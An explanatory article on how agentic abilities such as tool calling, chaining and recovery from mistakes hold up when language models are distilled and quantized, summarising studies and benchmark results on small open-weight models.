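# Which agentic capabilities survive distillation into small models on commodity hardware

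## What are agents, distillation and quantization?

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts. An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Agents look up records, deal with customers and repair software. The most capable ones run on their makers' servers, but distillation and quantization have made it possible to run others on laptops and single graphics cards. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, so they take up less memory. Either technique can weaken some of a model's abilities, and an agent relies on several of them at once.

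### One repair, step by step

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small software repair as its running example. A project has to work with a new version of a library it depends on. The example is a good one because the repair goes wrong partway through.

The model starts from a text containing the task and a list of tools with their names and arguments. Its first output is a tool call, a structured request such as `{"tool": "run_command", "arguments": {"command": "pytest"}}`. The harness, the software around the model, runs the project's tests and adds the printed result to the text. The model then continues the longer text with another call. Here the tests fail, and the agent traces the failure to a function that the new version of the library no longer has. It replaces that function throughout the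 project with its apparent successor. One targeted test now passes, but the full test suite shows that the edit has broken something else. The agent undoes the edit, writes a small wrapper that supports the new function and keeps the old behaviour, and reruns the targeted test and the full suite. Both pass, and the loop ends.

The full record of such a run is called a trajectory. *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) represents it as repeated cycles of a thought, an action and an observation. The model produces the thoughts and actions, and the environment produces the observations. In Luo and colleagues' notation, the agent picks action *a*ₜ based on the history *h*ₜ = (*q*, *o*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), where *q* is the task and each *o* is an observation. An early mistake therefore stays in the input to every later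 choice unless the harness trims the history.

Working harnesses can be nearly this simple. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which explains how the research group runs a coding benchmark, describes a loop with one tool for shell commands and two for viewing and changing files. After each turn, the harness shows the model how many tokens it has left. Every call passes the whole history back in, so the total number of tokens processed in a run grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. This is a bigger problem for a laptop than for a data centre.

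### Four abilities

Making a valid tool call is the narrowest ability the repair requires. The model has to pick a tool that exists and write its arguments in a form the harness can parse. A misspelt tool name or a missing bracket is enough to make the call fail.

Chaining calls is harder than making one, because the model has to use the output of one call in the next. For example, it has to open the file named in a test failure. Errors also accumulate. If each call is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, and nothing repairs the wrong ones, all ten calls in a chain will be right only about 60% of the time.

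Writing code is largely separate from both. A model can make a correctly formed call to save the wrapper even when the wrapper's code is wrong, and it may write good functions when asked but still garble the call to save them.

The rollback is an example of planning with recovery. The agent had a plan, found evidence against it, and had to undo an edit that had passed one test. A task without setbacks doesn't require this ability, so a benchmark of easy tasks can fail to show that a model lacks it.

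*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tests many of these abilities separately. It has 30 tasks in six tiers, and each tier adds one demand: following instructions without tools, making a single tool call, chaining two calls, branching on an intermediate result, merging conflicting sources, and carrying out a long plan under lasting constraints. No task involves editing files or writing programs, so coding skill doesn't affect the scores. The paper also sorts failures by type: inventing a tool, sending a malformed call, running out of steps, giving up after a promising start, and describing a plan without acting on it. These failures need different remedies. For example, allowing more steps may help an agent that ran out of them, but not one that quit early.

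*Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) divides agent ability differently, into action execution, workflow generation, long-context understanding and real-world application. Workflow generation means breaking a task into executable steps. That is only part of planning, which, as the repair shows, also includes responding when a step fails.

None of these abilities depends on the model alone. Luo and colleagues point out that when a repair involving a rollback passes, the model may have learned to roll back, a stored instruction may have recommended it, or the harness may have enforced it. Comparing two models as agents therefore requires using the same harness for both.

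### Teachers, students and open weights

In distillation the larger model is the teacher and the smaller one the student. Kang and colleagues took a teacher with 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and students from the same family with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The teacher worked through 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 mathematics problems as an agent that could search Wikipedia and run Python code. The researchers threw out the trajectories that ended in wrong answers and trained the students to reproduce the teacher's thoughts and actions in the rest. (Other methods match the teacher's token probabilities, or have the teacher correct the student's own attempts.)

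Before this training, most of the students below 7 billion parameters could not work as agents from instructions alone, often writing code that was wrong or that the harness could not parse. Afterwards, the 0.5-billion student did about as well as a 1.5-billion model trained only on the teacher's written reasoning, averaged over eight sets of questions. The tasks were limited to five steps, though, so they provide little evidence about repairs like the one above.

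Luo and colleagues use "agent distillation" more broadly, for any lasting transfer from teacher to student, including a library of saved instructions or a new rule in the harness. The older, narrower sense covers only changes to the student's weights, and it is the sense that matters for what a small model keeps. Showing a model an example in its prompt is not distillation in either sense, because the effect ends with the episode.

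A student can learn from text alone, so the teacher can be a closed model that users can access only through its provider's servers. The student is often an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it.

Open-weight models come in two designs. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token through a few of them. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) compares a dense Qwen 3.5 model with 27 billion parameters to a mixture-of-experts model from the same family with 35 billion, of which 3 billion are active per token. On six easier tasks, run three times each, the dense model succeeded in 17 of 18 runs, the mixture in 13, and a dense model with 4 billion parameters in 14. This suggests that active parameters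 may matter more than the total, but 18 runs per model is a small sample, and the 9-billion model succeeded in only 12, fewer than the 4-billion model. The mixture does far less arithmetic per token than the 27-billion dense model, but the machine must still store all 35 billion parameters, since any expert may be needed for the next token.

### Rounding the weights

After training, each weight is usually a 16-bit number, often in BF16 format. Quantization replaces it with a short integer code. Dong and colleagues give the general form, which subtracts an offset *Z* from the weight, divides by a scale *S*, and rounds to the nearest integer. To use the weight again, the software multiplies the code by *S* and adds *Z* back.

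If five weights range from −0.62 to 0.88, they span 1.50. Four-bit quantization has 16 codes, from 0 to 15, so it divides that span into 15 steps of 0.10. Two-bit quantization has only four codes, so it uses three steps of 0.50.

| Original weight | 4-bit code | Restored weight | 2-bit code | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.62 | 0 | −0.62 | 0 | −0.62 |
| −0.11 | 5 | −0.12 | 1 | −0.12 |
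| 0.04 | 7 | 0.08 | 1 | −0.12 |
| 0.27 | 9 | 0.28 | 2 | 0.38 |
| 0.88 | 15 | 0.88 | 3 | 0.88 |

At 4 bits the largest error is 0.04. At 2 bits two different weights, −0.11 and 0.04, round to the same negative value. A single extreme weight can cause similar errors even at 4 bits. If the last weight were 8.80, the step would grow to 0.63 and the three middle weights would all round to the same value. Quantization software therefore commonly splits the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. Storing one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" file may use 4.5 bits per weight.

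The memory that the weights need follows from a simple rule:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 GB at 16 bits, which is too much for a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, but only 13.5 GB at 4 bits, which fits with room to spare. The 35-billion-parameter mixture needs 17.5 GB at 4 bits, more than the dense 27-billion-parameter model, even though it does less arithmetic. The rule gives a minimum, because block scales and the working memory for the agent's growing history take additional space. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) reports that a 4-bit model with 9 billion parameters fits in roughly 6.5 GB, compared with the 4.5 GB given by the rule.

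Someone with a fixed amount of memory usually has to choose between a larger model at fewer bits and a smaller one at more bits. Dong and colleagues note that a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes up about as much space as a 14-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, which is 14 GB by the rule. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, the 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits was more accurate and faster than the 4-billion-parameter model from the same family at 16 bits, and it took up less space. According to *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), people almost never run small open-weight models at full precision. They get a model that would fill 14 to 22 GB at 16 bits as a 3-bit or 4-bit file.

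### Four benchmarks

Most measurements of these agents come from a few shared sets of tasks.

τ²-bench tests customer service. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, have the agent handle requests in an airline, a shop and a telecom company while keeping to the company's policy. A second language model plays the customer, and in the telecom tasks this customer can also act, for instance by switching off airplane mode on a simulated phone.

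SWE-bench Verified tests short code repairs on 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects, graded by tests that the agent does not see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found material faults in 59.4% of them. Every frontier model it probed could also reproduce some of the published fixes or problem texts from memory. A small model may have been trained on the same fixes, directly or through its teacher, so the gap between two versions of one model is probably better evidence than either score alone.

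Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes version 2.0 as 89 hand-made tasks, such as compiling code, configuring systems or training models, each with a test script that checks the outcome. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* lists scores for combinations of model and harness, because the harness can change the result.

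DeepSWE tests agents on long software tasks. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 tasks across 91 active projects in five programming languages, and the company Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch to keep the answers out of training data. *SWE-Touch* (2026), a study of coding agents whose users edit the code while the agents work, reports that the reference solutions change an average of 730.2 lines in DeepSWE, compared with 13.3 for the repairs in SWE-bench Verified.

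### Size, training or precision

Suppose a 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits attempts the library repair and never undoes its bad edit. It may have too few parameters to keep track of the whole situation. Its training may have included only runs that succeeded without mistakes, with no examples of undoing an edit. Or rounding the weights may have damaged an ability that the 16-bit version has. The failure looks the same in all three cases, and few studies distinguish between them.

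Precision is the easiest factor to isolate, because a researcher can run the same weights at 16 bits and at 4. Training is the next easiest. Kang and colleagues held size constant and changed what the student models learned from. Size is the hardest to isolate, because other things usually change with it. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of what quantized models forget, notes that models from different families differ in training data and tuning as well as in parameter count. Comparing models within one family only partly helps, because developers release the weights without showing how much data and computation went into each size.

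Karmakar and Chatterjee's results show that a model's size can be a poor guide to how well it calls tools. In the Ministral 3 family, the 14-billion-parameter model passed 24% of single-call runs, while the 8-billion-parameter model passed 84%. Another model, with 24 billion parameters, passed 93% of single calls but only 16% of two-call chains. Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect a mismatch between that model's tool-call format and the software that served it, which would mean the cause was not in the model's weights.

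*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* is one of the few studies to vary both size and precision within a model family. Its 9-billion-parameter agent scored 81.3% at 16-bit precision and 80.0% at 4-bit, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. However, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that quantization can change aspects of a coding agent's behaviour that a final score does not measure, including its tool calls, its successive revisions and the way its runs fail. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, Hu (2026) compared how well 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two models recovered from temporary tool failures. Which version did better depended on the wording of the prompt and the choice of which tasks to count.

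## How is an agent's behaviour distilled into a smaller model?

The student usually learns by imitating the teacher's trajectories, normally only the successful ones. Each trajectory becomes one long training text. The training software gives the student the text up to some point and computes the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token. It then adjusts the student's weights to raise that probability, and repeats this for every token in the teacher's thoughts and actions.

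In the notation of Kang and colleagues, slightly simplified, the quantity that training reduces is

loss = − Σₜ log *p*ₛ(*r*ₜ, *a*ₜ | *q*, *τ*₍<ₜ₎)

where *p*ₛ is the probability the student assigns, *r*ₜ and *a*ₜ are the teacher's thought and action at step *t*, *q* is the task, and *τ*₍<ₜ₎ is everything that happened before that step. A token to which the student gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore changes the student most where it would have done something different.

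The observations are part of *τ*₍<ₜ₎, so the student reads them, but they add nothing to the loss. *SOD* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is because the environment produces these tokens, not the model. In the library repair, for example, the test output depends on the project. A student trained to predict that output would use some of its limited capacity to do so, and could learn to invent a result after a call instead of waiting for the real one.

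### Small students with tools

An older technique, reasoning distillation, uses nearly the same loss, but the teacher's text is a single written solution with no tool calls. The student therefore has to store the facts in its weights and do the arithmetic without tools. Kang and colleagues compared the two approaches on eight sets of questions. Four sets need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and four are mathematics, ranging from sums with large numbers to olympiad problems. Only two sets, HotpotQA and MATH, match the training data.

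They also added two refinements. One, the first-thought prefix, addresses a weakness in the teacher, which solved 79.2% of the MATH questions when prompted to reason in writing but only 69.2% as an agent. As an agent, it tended to start calculating without setting out what the problem required. The researchers therefore had the teacher begin a written solution and used its first step to open the agent's first thought. The students learn from the resulting trajectories and don't need the prefix themselves.

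The student uses self-consistent action generation after training, while it works on a task. At each step it writes eight candidate actions. The harness runs them all, drops those that cause errors, and keeps one that produced the most common result. This is safe for searches and calculations because they change nothing. The library repair does change the project, so the harness would need eight copies of it, one for each candidate.

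| Average score over eight sets (%) | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on reasoning text | 13.6 | 21.2 | 27.7 | 33.5 |
| Same, with retrieved documents | 15.9 | 24.6 | 28.5 | 32.1 |
| Agent before distillation | 1.8 | 7.9 | 21.2 | 36.5 |
| Agent after distillation | 19.2 | 28.0 | 33.6 | 39.9 |
| Same, with both refinements | 21.9 | 30.5 | 36.6 | 42.6 |

With both refinements, each agent beat the next larger student trained on reasoning text alone. Kang and colleagues describe their agents as matching models two to four times larger. The fourfold figure comes from comparing the 7-billion-parameter agent with the 32-billion-parameter teacher rather than with a distilled student. The teacher scored 39.5 in that comparison, where it reasoned only in text, and 46.0 when working as an agent.

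Some of the gain comes from having tools. On HotpotQA, the 0.5-billion-parameter student scored 13.2 after training on reasoning text, 29.2 when it also received retrieved documents, and 33.4 as an agent with both refinements. The 1.5-billion student with retrieved documents also averaged higher than the 0.5-billion agent. On MATH, the 3-billion and 7-billion agents scored slightly lower than students of the same size that reasoned in writing, perhaps because Qwen's developers had already trained these models heavily on written solutions.

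Distillation helped the smallest students most, which could barely act as agents before it. The 7-billion-parameter model already could, and it gained only about three points before the refinements. The smaller agents also searched less than the larger ones, and often kept relying on the first document they found even when it didn't contain the answer.

### When the student leaves the teacher's path

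Imitation trains the student only on situations that the teacher got into, a limitation that five-step tasks mostly hide. Suppose the student, working alone on the library repair, edits the wrong file. The tests then fail with an error that isn't in the training data, because the teacher never edited that file. The student is now more likely to make a second mistake, which takes it further from anything it has seen. Discarding the teacher's failures makes this limitation worse, since it removes many examples of things going wrong.

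On-policy distillation closes the gap by having the student act during training. The teacher doesn't act. It reads the student's trajectory and gives, for each token the student wrote, the probability that it would have written the same one. The loss, again averaged over many trajectories, is

loss = Σ [log *p*ₛ(*y*) − log *p*ₜ(*y*)]

where the sum runs over the student's tokens *y*, and *p*ₛ and *p*ₜ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for each token given everything before it. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.06, the term is log 10, or about 2.3, and training makes the token less likely. The average of this sum is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The student gets feedback on every token, where ordinary reinforcement learning gives it one reward for the whole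 run. The price is that the teacher has to supply probabilities for text it did not write, which in practice usually means an open-weight teacher.

*TCOD* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared imitation with on-policy distillation in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks that allows up to 30 turns. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model specialized for ALFWorld through reinforcement learning. A 3-billion-parameter student completed 32.1% of tasks after imitation and 65.7% after on-policy distillation.

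### Drift over a long run

On-policy distillation relies on the teacher's probabilities being a good guide in whatever states the student reaches, but they become less reliable as a run goes on. Wang and colleagues found that the divergence between student and teacher rises with each turn. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the teacher's perplexity, which is high when the teacher assigns low probability to the student's tokens. Perplexity also rose from turn to turn, and another 100 steps of training barely lowered it.

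Neither measurement proves that the teacher's guidance gets worse. A teacher that confidently rejects a bad action also gives it a low probability, which is the feedback the student needs. Zhong and colleagues provide better evidence because they also measured the teacher's entropy, or how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They sampled 800 trajectories of small models solving problems with a Python interpreter. After wrong tool calls, the teacher's entropy rose and became erratic, so it did not clearly favour any next token for the student to learn. The divergence also jumped after these calls, while it grew gradually in reasoning without tools. A wrong call puts a misleading result into the history, and every later step builds on it.

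The damage may depend heavily on a few steps. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *UOPD*, let a student work in ALFWorld and replaced one of its actions with the teacher's, without training either model. Replacing an action in which the teacher had low confidence raised the student's success rate from about 14% to 26%, while replacing an action at random raised it only to 16%.

Each of the three groups that measured drift also proposed a remedy for it:

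- Wang and colleagues limit how far the student goes. It starts with runs of a single turn, and the limit grows by one turn every few training steps. In a second version the teacher's actions carry a task almost to completion and the student finishes it, taking over earlier and earlier as training proceeds.
- Li and colleagues have the teacher take some of the turns. The probability that it takes any given turn starts at 1 and falls to 0 over the first 80% of training, after which the student works alone.
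- Zhong and colleagues leave the runs as they are and reduce the weight of the feedback where student and teacher have drifted apart. If *d*₁ is the average gap between their log-probabilities in the first step and *d*ₖ the gap in step *k*, the weight of step *k* is roughly *d*₁/*d*ₖ, up to a fixed maximum. A gap that has grown from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the weight to a quarter. They combine this with a reward for correct final answers.

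| Study and tasks | Student | Before training | Imitation | Plain on-policy | With remedy | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: ALFWorld | 3B | 7.9 | 32.1 | 65.7 | 81.4 | 85.7 |
| | 7B | 9.3 | 54.3 | 75.4 | 86.4 | 85.7 |
| Li and colleagues: household, science and shopping tasks | 0.6B | 1.6 | – | 11.3 | 15.0 | 27.7 |
| | 1.7B | 6.6 | – | 16.1 | 19.9 | 27.7 |
| | 4B | 17.1 | – | 21.1 | 25.4 | 27.7 |
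| Zhong and colleagues: mathematics, science and code | 0.6B | 12.2 | 9.0 | 20.0 | 24.2 | 61.6 |
| | 1.7B | 17.1 | 25.9 | 36.3 | 43.0 | 61.6 |

(All figures are percentages of tasks solved. For Wang and colleagues the table gives the better version of the remedy.)

The remedies help in every row, but the size of the gain is less certain. Wang and colleagues report that plain on-policy distillation from a general 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher collapsed for their smallest students. The 1.7-billion-parameter student ended up solving 0.3% of ALFWorld tasks, and their remedy raised this to about 24%. Li and colleagues got 23.6% from plain on-policy distillation and 27.9% from Wang and colleagues' remedy, using a student of the same size, a teacher of the same type and the same training software. So collapse is not inevitable at this size, and the remedy may add a few points, rather than twenty,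 to a baseline that works.

Wang and colleagues also argue that students can surpass their teacher. On 121 tasks that the teacher had failed in ten attempts, the teacher later scored 6.6% and the best 7-billion-parameter student scored 20.7%. But the tasks were chosen because the teacher had failed them, which puts it at a disadvantage against any other model. A student trained with plain on-policy distillation also beat the teacher on these tasks, scoring 13.2%.

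Two side experiments bear on recovery from mistakes. Li and colleagues kept the teacher's share of turns constant throughout training. With a share of 75% rather than 25%, the student earned more partial credit but completed fewer tasks (14.8% instead of 16.1%), because it had too little practice at finishing a task alone. Zhong and colleagues ignored all feedback after the first wrong tool call. This scored 31.9%, against 34.7% when every step was treated equally, so a student can still learn from the steps that follow a mistake.

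A larger teacher can make the drift worse. When Zhong and colleagues replaced their 4-billion-parameter teacher with a 14-billion-parameter one, plain on-policy distillation produced a worse 0.6-billion-parameter student, but distillation with their weighting produced a better one.

### Rewarding the student instead

The teacher can also shape a reward for reinforcement learning. In *MENTOR*, Choi, Song and colleagues (2025) let students attempt mathematics problems with Python tools and scored each attempt on whether the answer was correct, whether the student had used the same set of tools as the teacher, in any order, and whether every call had run without an error. The teacher had 235 billion parameters and the students between 1.5 and 8 billion.

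The design is a compromise between two earlier rewards. Small student models rewarded only for the final answer tended increasingly to avoid tools. Rewarding them for matching the teacher's sequence of calls got them to use tools, but they made more and more invalid calls.

Choi and colleagues then tested the students with tools that had not appeared in training. On BFCL-v4, a function-calling benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student scored 26.4% before training and 26.5% after imitation, so imitation taught it almost nothing that carried over to new tools. Rewarding correct answers alone raised the score to 32.9%, and the combined reward raised it to 33.5%, so practice mattered far more on this test than guidance from the teacher. The teacher-based rewards made a larger difference on questions that required retrieving documents, where they raised the score from 18.9% to 20.7%.

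Reinforcement learning without a teacher works only if the student sometimes succeeds. When Zhong and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student with rewards for correct answers alone, its average score fell slightly. Choi and colleagues note that the Qwen models they used could already make working tool calls, and suggest a short round of imitation training before reinforcement learning for models that can't.

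### The best teacher is not always the best agent

Students learn from the form of a trajectory as well as its result, so a good agent may be a poor teacher. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, using four teachers with the same harness. They turned questions from the programming site Stack Overflow into command-line tasks and kept 8,100 that all four teachers had solved. They then trained the same two students, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, on each teacher's successful runs and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

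| Teacher | Teacher's own score (%) | Turns per run | Actions with a relevant check first (%) | 8B student (%) | 32B student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 13.4 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

The strongest teacher agent produced the weakest students, and the weakest teacher produced the strongest. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how often a teacher checks a file or folder before acting on it. They count an action as checked if an earlier command inspected the file or folder it affects, for example by reading a script before running it. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly skipped these checks and was usually right anyway, but a small student that copies this habit is less likely to be right.

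Run length alone doesn't explain the result. Among DeepSeek-V3.2's successful runs on the same tasks, students trained on the longest did slightly worse than those trained on the shortest. The most convincing test changed the behaviour of a single teacher. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to inspect the relevant files before changing anything, and its share of checked actions rose from 2.5% to 6.6%. The 32-billion-parameter student trained on the new runs scored 19.5%, about four points more than before.

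Another test kept the inspection commands in DeepSeek-V3.2's trajectories but removed them from the loss, so the student could read them without learning to issue them. The 32-billion-parameter student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. This differs from leaving out observations, because the command is the agent's own action and only its output comes from the environment. The test also removed about 40% of the turns the student could learn from, which probably explains part of the fall. With equal numbers of turns removed, removing relevant checks lowered the score to about 17%, and removing other inspections lowered it to 19.7%.

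Even failed runs had some value for training. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 16.1% after training on 2,500 runs in which DeepSeek-V3.2 had failed, about the same as after training on 8,100 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6. The 8-billion-parameter student scored only 3.5% after training on the same failed runs. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so each task is worth 1.1 points, and the smaller gaps in these comparisons amount to one or two tasks. The four-point gain from changing Claude's instructions amounts to only about four tasks, but it is consistent with the comparison between teachers.

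### What the student copies

*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) examines whether a student also takes on its teacher's working habits. The study reduces coding agents' trajectories to sequences of actions such as searching, reading, editing and testing, and compares how often each agent uses each pattern of actions. Differences are scored from 0 (identical habits) to 1 (nothing in common). SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model trained on trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, differed from its teacher by 0.25. Models from the same family but different generations differed by 0.52 on average, and the same model in two different harnesses by 0.53.

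The teacher and student both run tests straight after creating a file far more often than the other agents do. The student's actions are also less varied than the teacher's. These findings come from only one teacher and one student, and there is little sign that the resemblance explains the student's success. The student's successful runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's tool patterns, and its failed runs shared 19.3%.

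### Learning without the teacher's reasoning

The imitation described so far includes the teacher's thoughts, but providers of closed models often hide these and return only the actions and, at most, a summary of the reasoning. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) tests how much a student loses without the thoughts, using Qwen3 models that already reasoned before answering. In the action-only version, each training example has an empty space where the reasoning would go, followed by the teacher's action. When the student later works as an agent, it fills that space with its own reasoning. Another version adds a short summary of the teacher's reasoning between the empty space and the action.

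To keep the students from losing other abilities, 3 of every 20 training examples came from the student's own earlier answers on unrelated subjects, with a penalty for moving away from its original probabilities. Training on the full reasoning lowered the 4-billion-parameter student's score on a mathematics competition from 74.7% to 68.9% without these measures, but only to 74.2% with them.

The main test was AppWorld, in which an agent operates everyday apps on a user's behalf. The training data came from only 90 tasks, with three runs of each.

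| AppWorld tasks completed (%) | 4B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| Open teacher (Qwen3.6-27B, 60.7): full reasoning | 29.2 | 27.8 |
| Open teacher: actions only | 17.9 | 25.4 |
| Open teacher: actions and summaries | 34.5 | 29.8 |
| Closed teacher (GPT-5.6 Luna, 89.3): actions only | 35.1 | 44.4 |
| Closed teacher: actions and summaries | 48.2 | 59.1 |

Training on actions alone more than doubled both students' scores. This was clearly worse than training with the full reasoning for the 4-billion-parameter student, but for the 32-billion-parameter student the difference was within the variation between training runs. Summaries of the reasoning worked at least as well as the full reasoning at both sizes. Hiding a model's reasoning therefore does little to prevent others from distilling its agentic behaviour, particularly if the provider returns summaries.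 The same method worked for repairing software.

Here the stronger teacher produced much stronger students, which seems to contradict Yang and colleagues. However, Yang and colleagues compared only tasks that every teacher had solved, to isolate the effect of the trajectories' form. Kopiczko and colleagues used all of each teacher's AppWorld runs, so the stronger teacher's students also saw more tasks done correctly. A developer's choice of teacher affects both the form of the trajectories and how many tasks the student sees done correctly.

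### Small models that are already distilled

Almost every student in these experiments is a Qwen model that may already have been distilled before the experiment's own training began. Kang and colleagues describe distilling written reasoning as a common part of preparing models for release, citing the reports on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training the dense models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the 30-billion mixture of experts, on outputs and then token probabilities from larger Qwen3 models. The 30-billion model, which Li and colleagues used as a teacher, was therefore itself distilled from larger models.

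Other developers do the same. Google distilled all the Gemma 3 models, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). In 2024, Meta made the Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters by cutting down a model with 8 billion. It then trained these smaller models on token probabilities from models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

This limits what a comparison of released models can show. If Qwen3-8B does worse than Qwen3-32B as an agent, the cause may be its size or its training, since Qwen3-32B did not go through the same distillation. Most of these studies compare one student model before and after training, which shows what further distillation adds. Finding out what distillation loses would require a model of the same size trained equally thoroughly without a teacher. Choi and colleagues' student models that learned from correct answers alone come closest. They nearly matched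 the teacher-guided ones on unfamiliar tools, but they too started from released Qwen models.

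## How much tool use do small models keep?

Many released small models are already distilled, so testing them shows how well they use tools, but not how much of that ability they lost in distillation. The broadest such test is AgentFloor, the six-tier benchmark from May 2026. Karmakar and Chatterjee used it to test 16 open-weight models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, and compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5. Across 16,542 runs, single tool calls became reliable at about 3 billion parameters, but long plans almost always failed at every size.

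### Six tiers

The agent has eight tools for actions such as searching records, looking one up, checking a constraint or submitting a decision. The tools work on the same small database in every run. Each tier has five tasks, and each task comes in five wordings. The harness allows one step in the lowest tier and ten in the highest. To pass, an agent has to reach the right answer through the required calls, without inventing a tool or repeating an identical call.

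| Runs passed (%) | No tools | One call | Two-call chain | Branching | Conflicting sources | Long plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 80 | 44 | 39 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 44 | 68 | 80 | 40 | 32 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 72 | 88 | 56 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 92 | 76 | 72 | 20 | 36 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 75 | 84 | 84 | 56 | 16 | 16 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 100 | 96 | 72 | 59 | 32 | 0 |
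| GPT-5 | 80 | 98 | 82 | 51 | 42 | 10 |

Karmakar and Chatterjee count a model as reliable at a given level only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval reaches that level. By this standard, Ministral 3 3B is the smallest model that makes single tool calls at 80% reliability. No open-weight model reaches 80% on two-call chains. The best two, Ministral 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, passed 84% of runs, but their intervals start at 78%.

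Scores drop most sharply on branching tasks, where the agent might have to order an item if it is in stock and otherwise look for a substitute. Qwen3 14B fell from 84% on chains to 16% on branching tasks, and no model, including GPT-5, reached 60%.

Across all six tiers, Gemma 4 26B passed 60.0% of 270 matched runs and GPT-5 passed 59.6%. All nine of GPT-5's failures without tools came from one incident-summary task, in which it used technical synonyms that the keyword check did not accept. If those runs counted as passes, GPT-5 would lead by about three points. Each of the three middle tiers has only 45 matched runs, too few to show which model is better there.

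Running Gemma on a Mac, at an assumed 50 cents an hour, cost about a fifteenth as much per passed task as GPT-5, and each pass took 16 seconds, compared with 41 for GPT-5. Gemma is fast partly because it is a mixture of experts. It uses only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters for each token, according to Ollama, which makes software for running models locally.

### How the runs failed

The long-plan tasks need 8 to 12 calls, and every call must satisfy constraints set at the start. The ten-step limit leaves little or no room for mistakes. Gemma 4 26B failed all 125 of its runs. It ran out of steps in 41% of them, called a nonexistent tool in 36%, and stopped early after some successful calls in 23%. GPT-5 never called a nonexistent tool and seldom ran out of steps. It stopped early in 39% of its runs, and in another 24% it described a plan but made at most one call.

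Karmakar and Chatterjee tried four changes that leave a model's weights alone:

- **Requiring a submission.** They added an instruction that the agent must call the tool that submits its decision. On one long-plan task, Ministral 3 8B went from no passes in five runs to five. It had been making the right calls and then writing its answer as ordinary text. The same instruction did nothing for four other models, GPT-5 among them, which failed before they had an answer to submit.
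- **Doubling the step limit.** GPT-5 passed one long-plan task in four of nine runs instead of one. On the other nine tasks in the top two tiers, it never used the extra steps.
- **Turning off written reasoning.** On two-call chains, Qwen3 32B gained 12 points without it, while the 14-billion and 8-billion versions lost 12 and 9.
- **Planning first.** A prompt divided the work into planning, executing and submitting. All four models tested got worse: Gemma 4 26B by 5 points, Qwen3 32B by 6, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B by 14 and Ministral 3 8B by 33.

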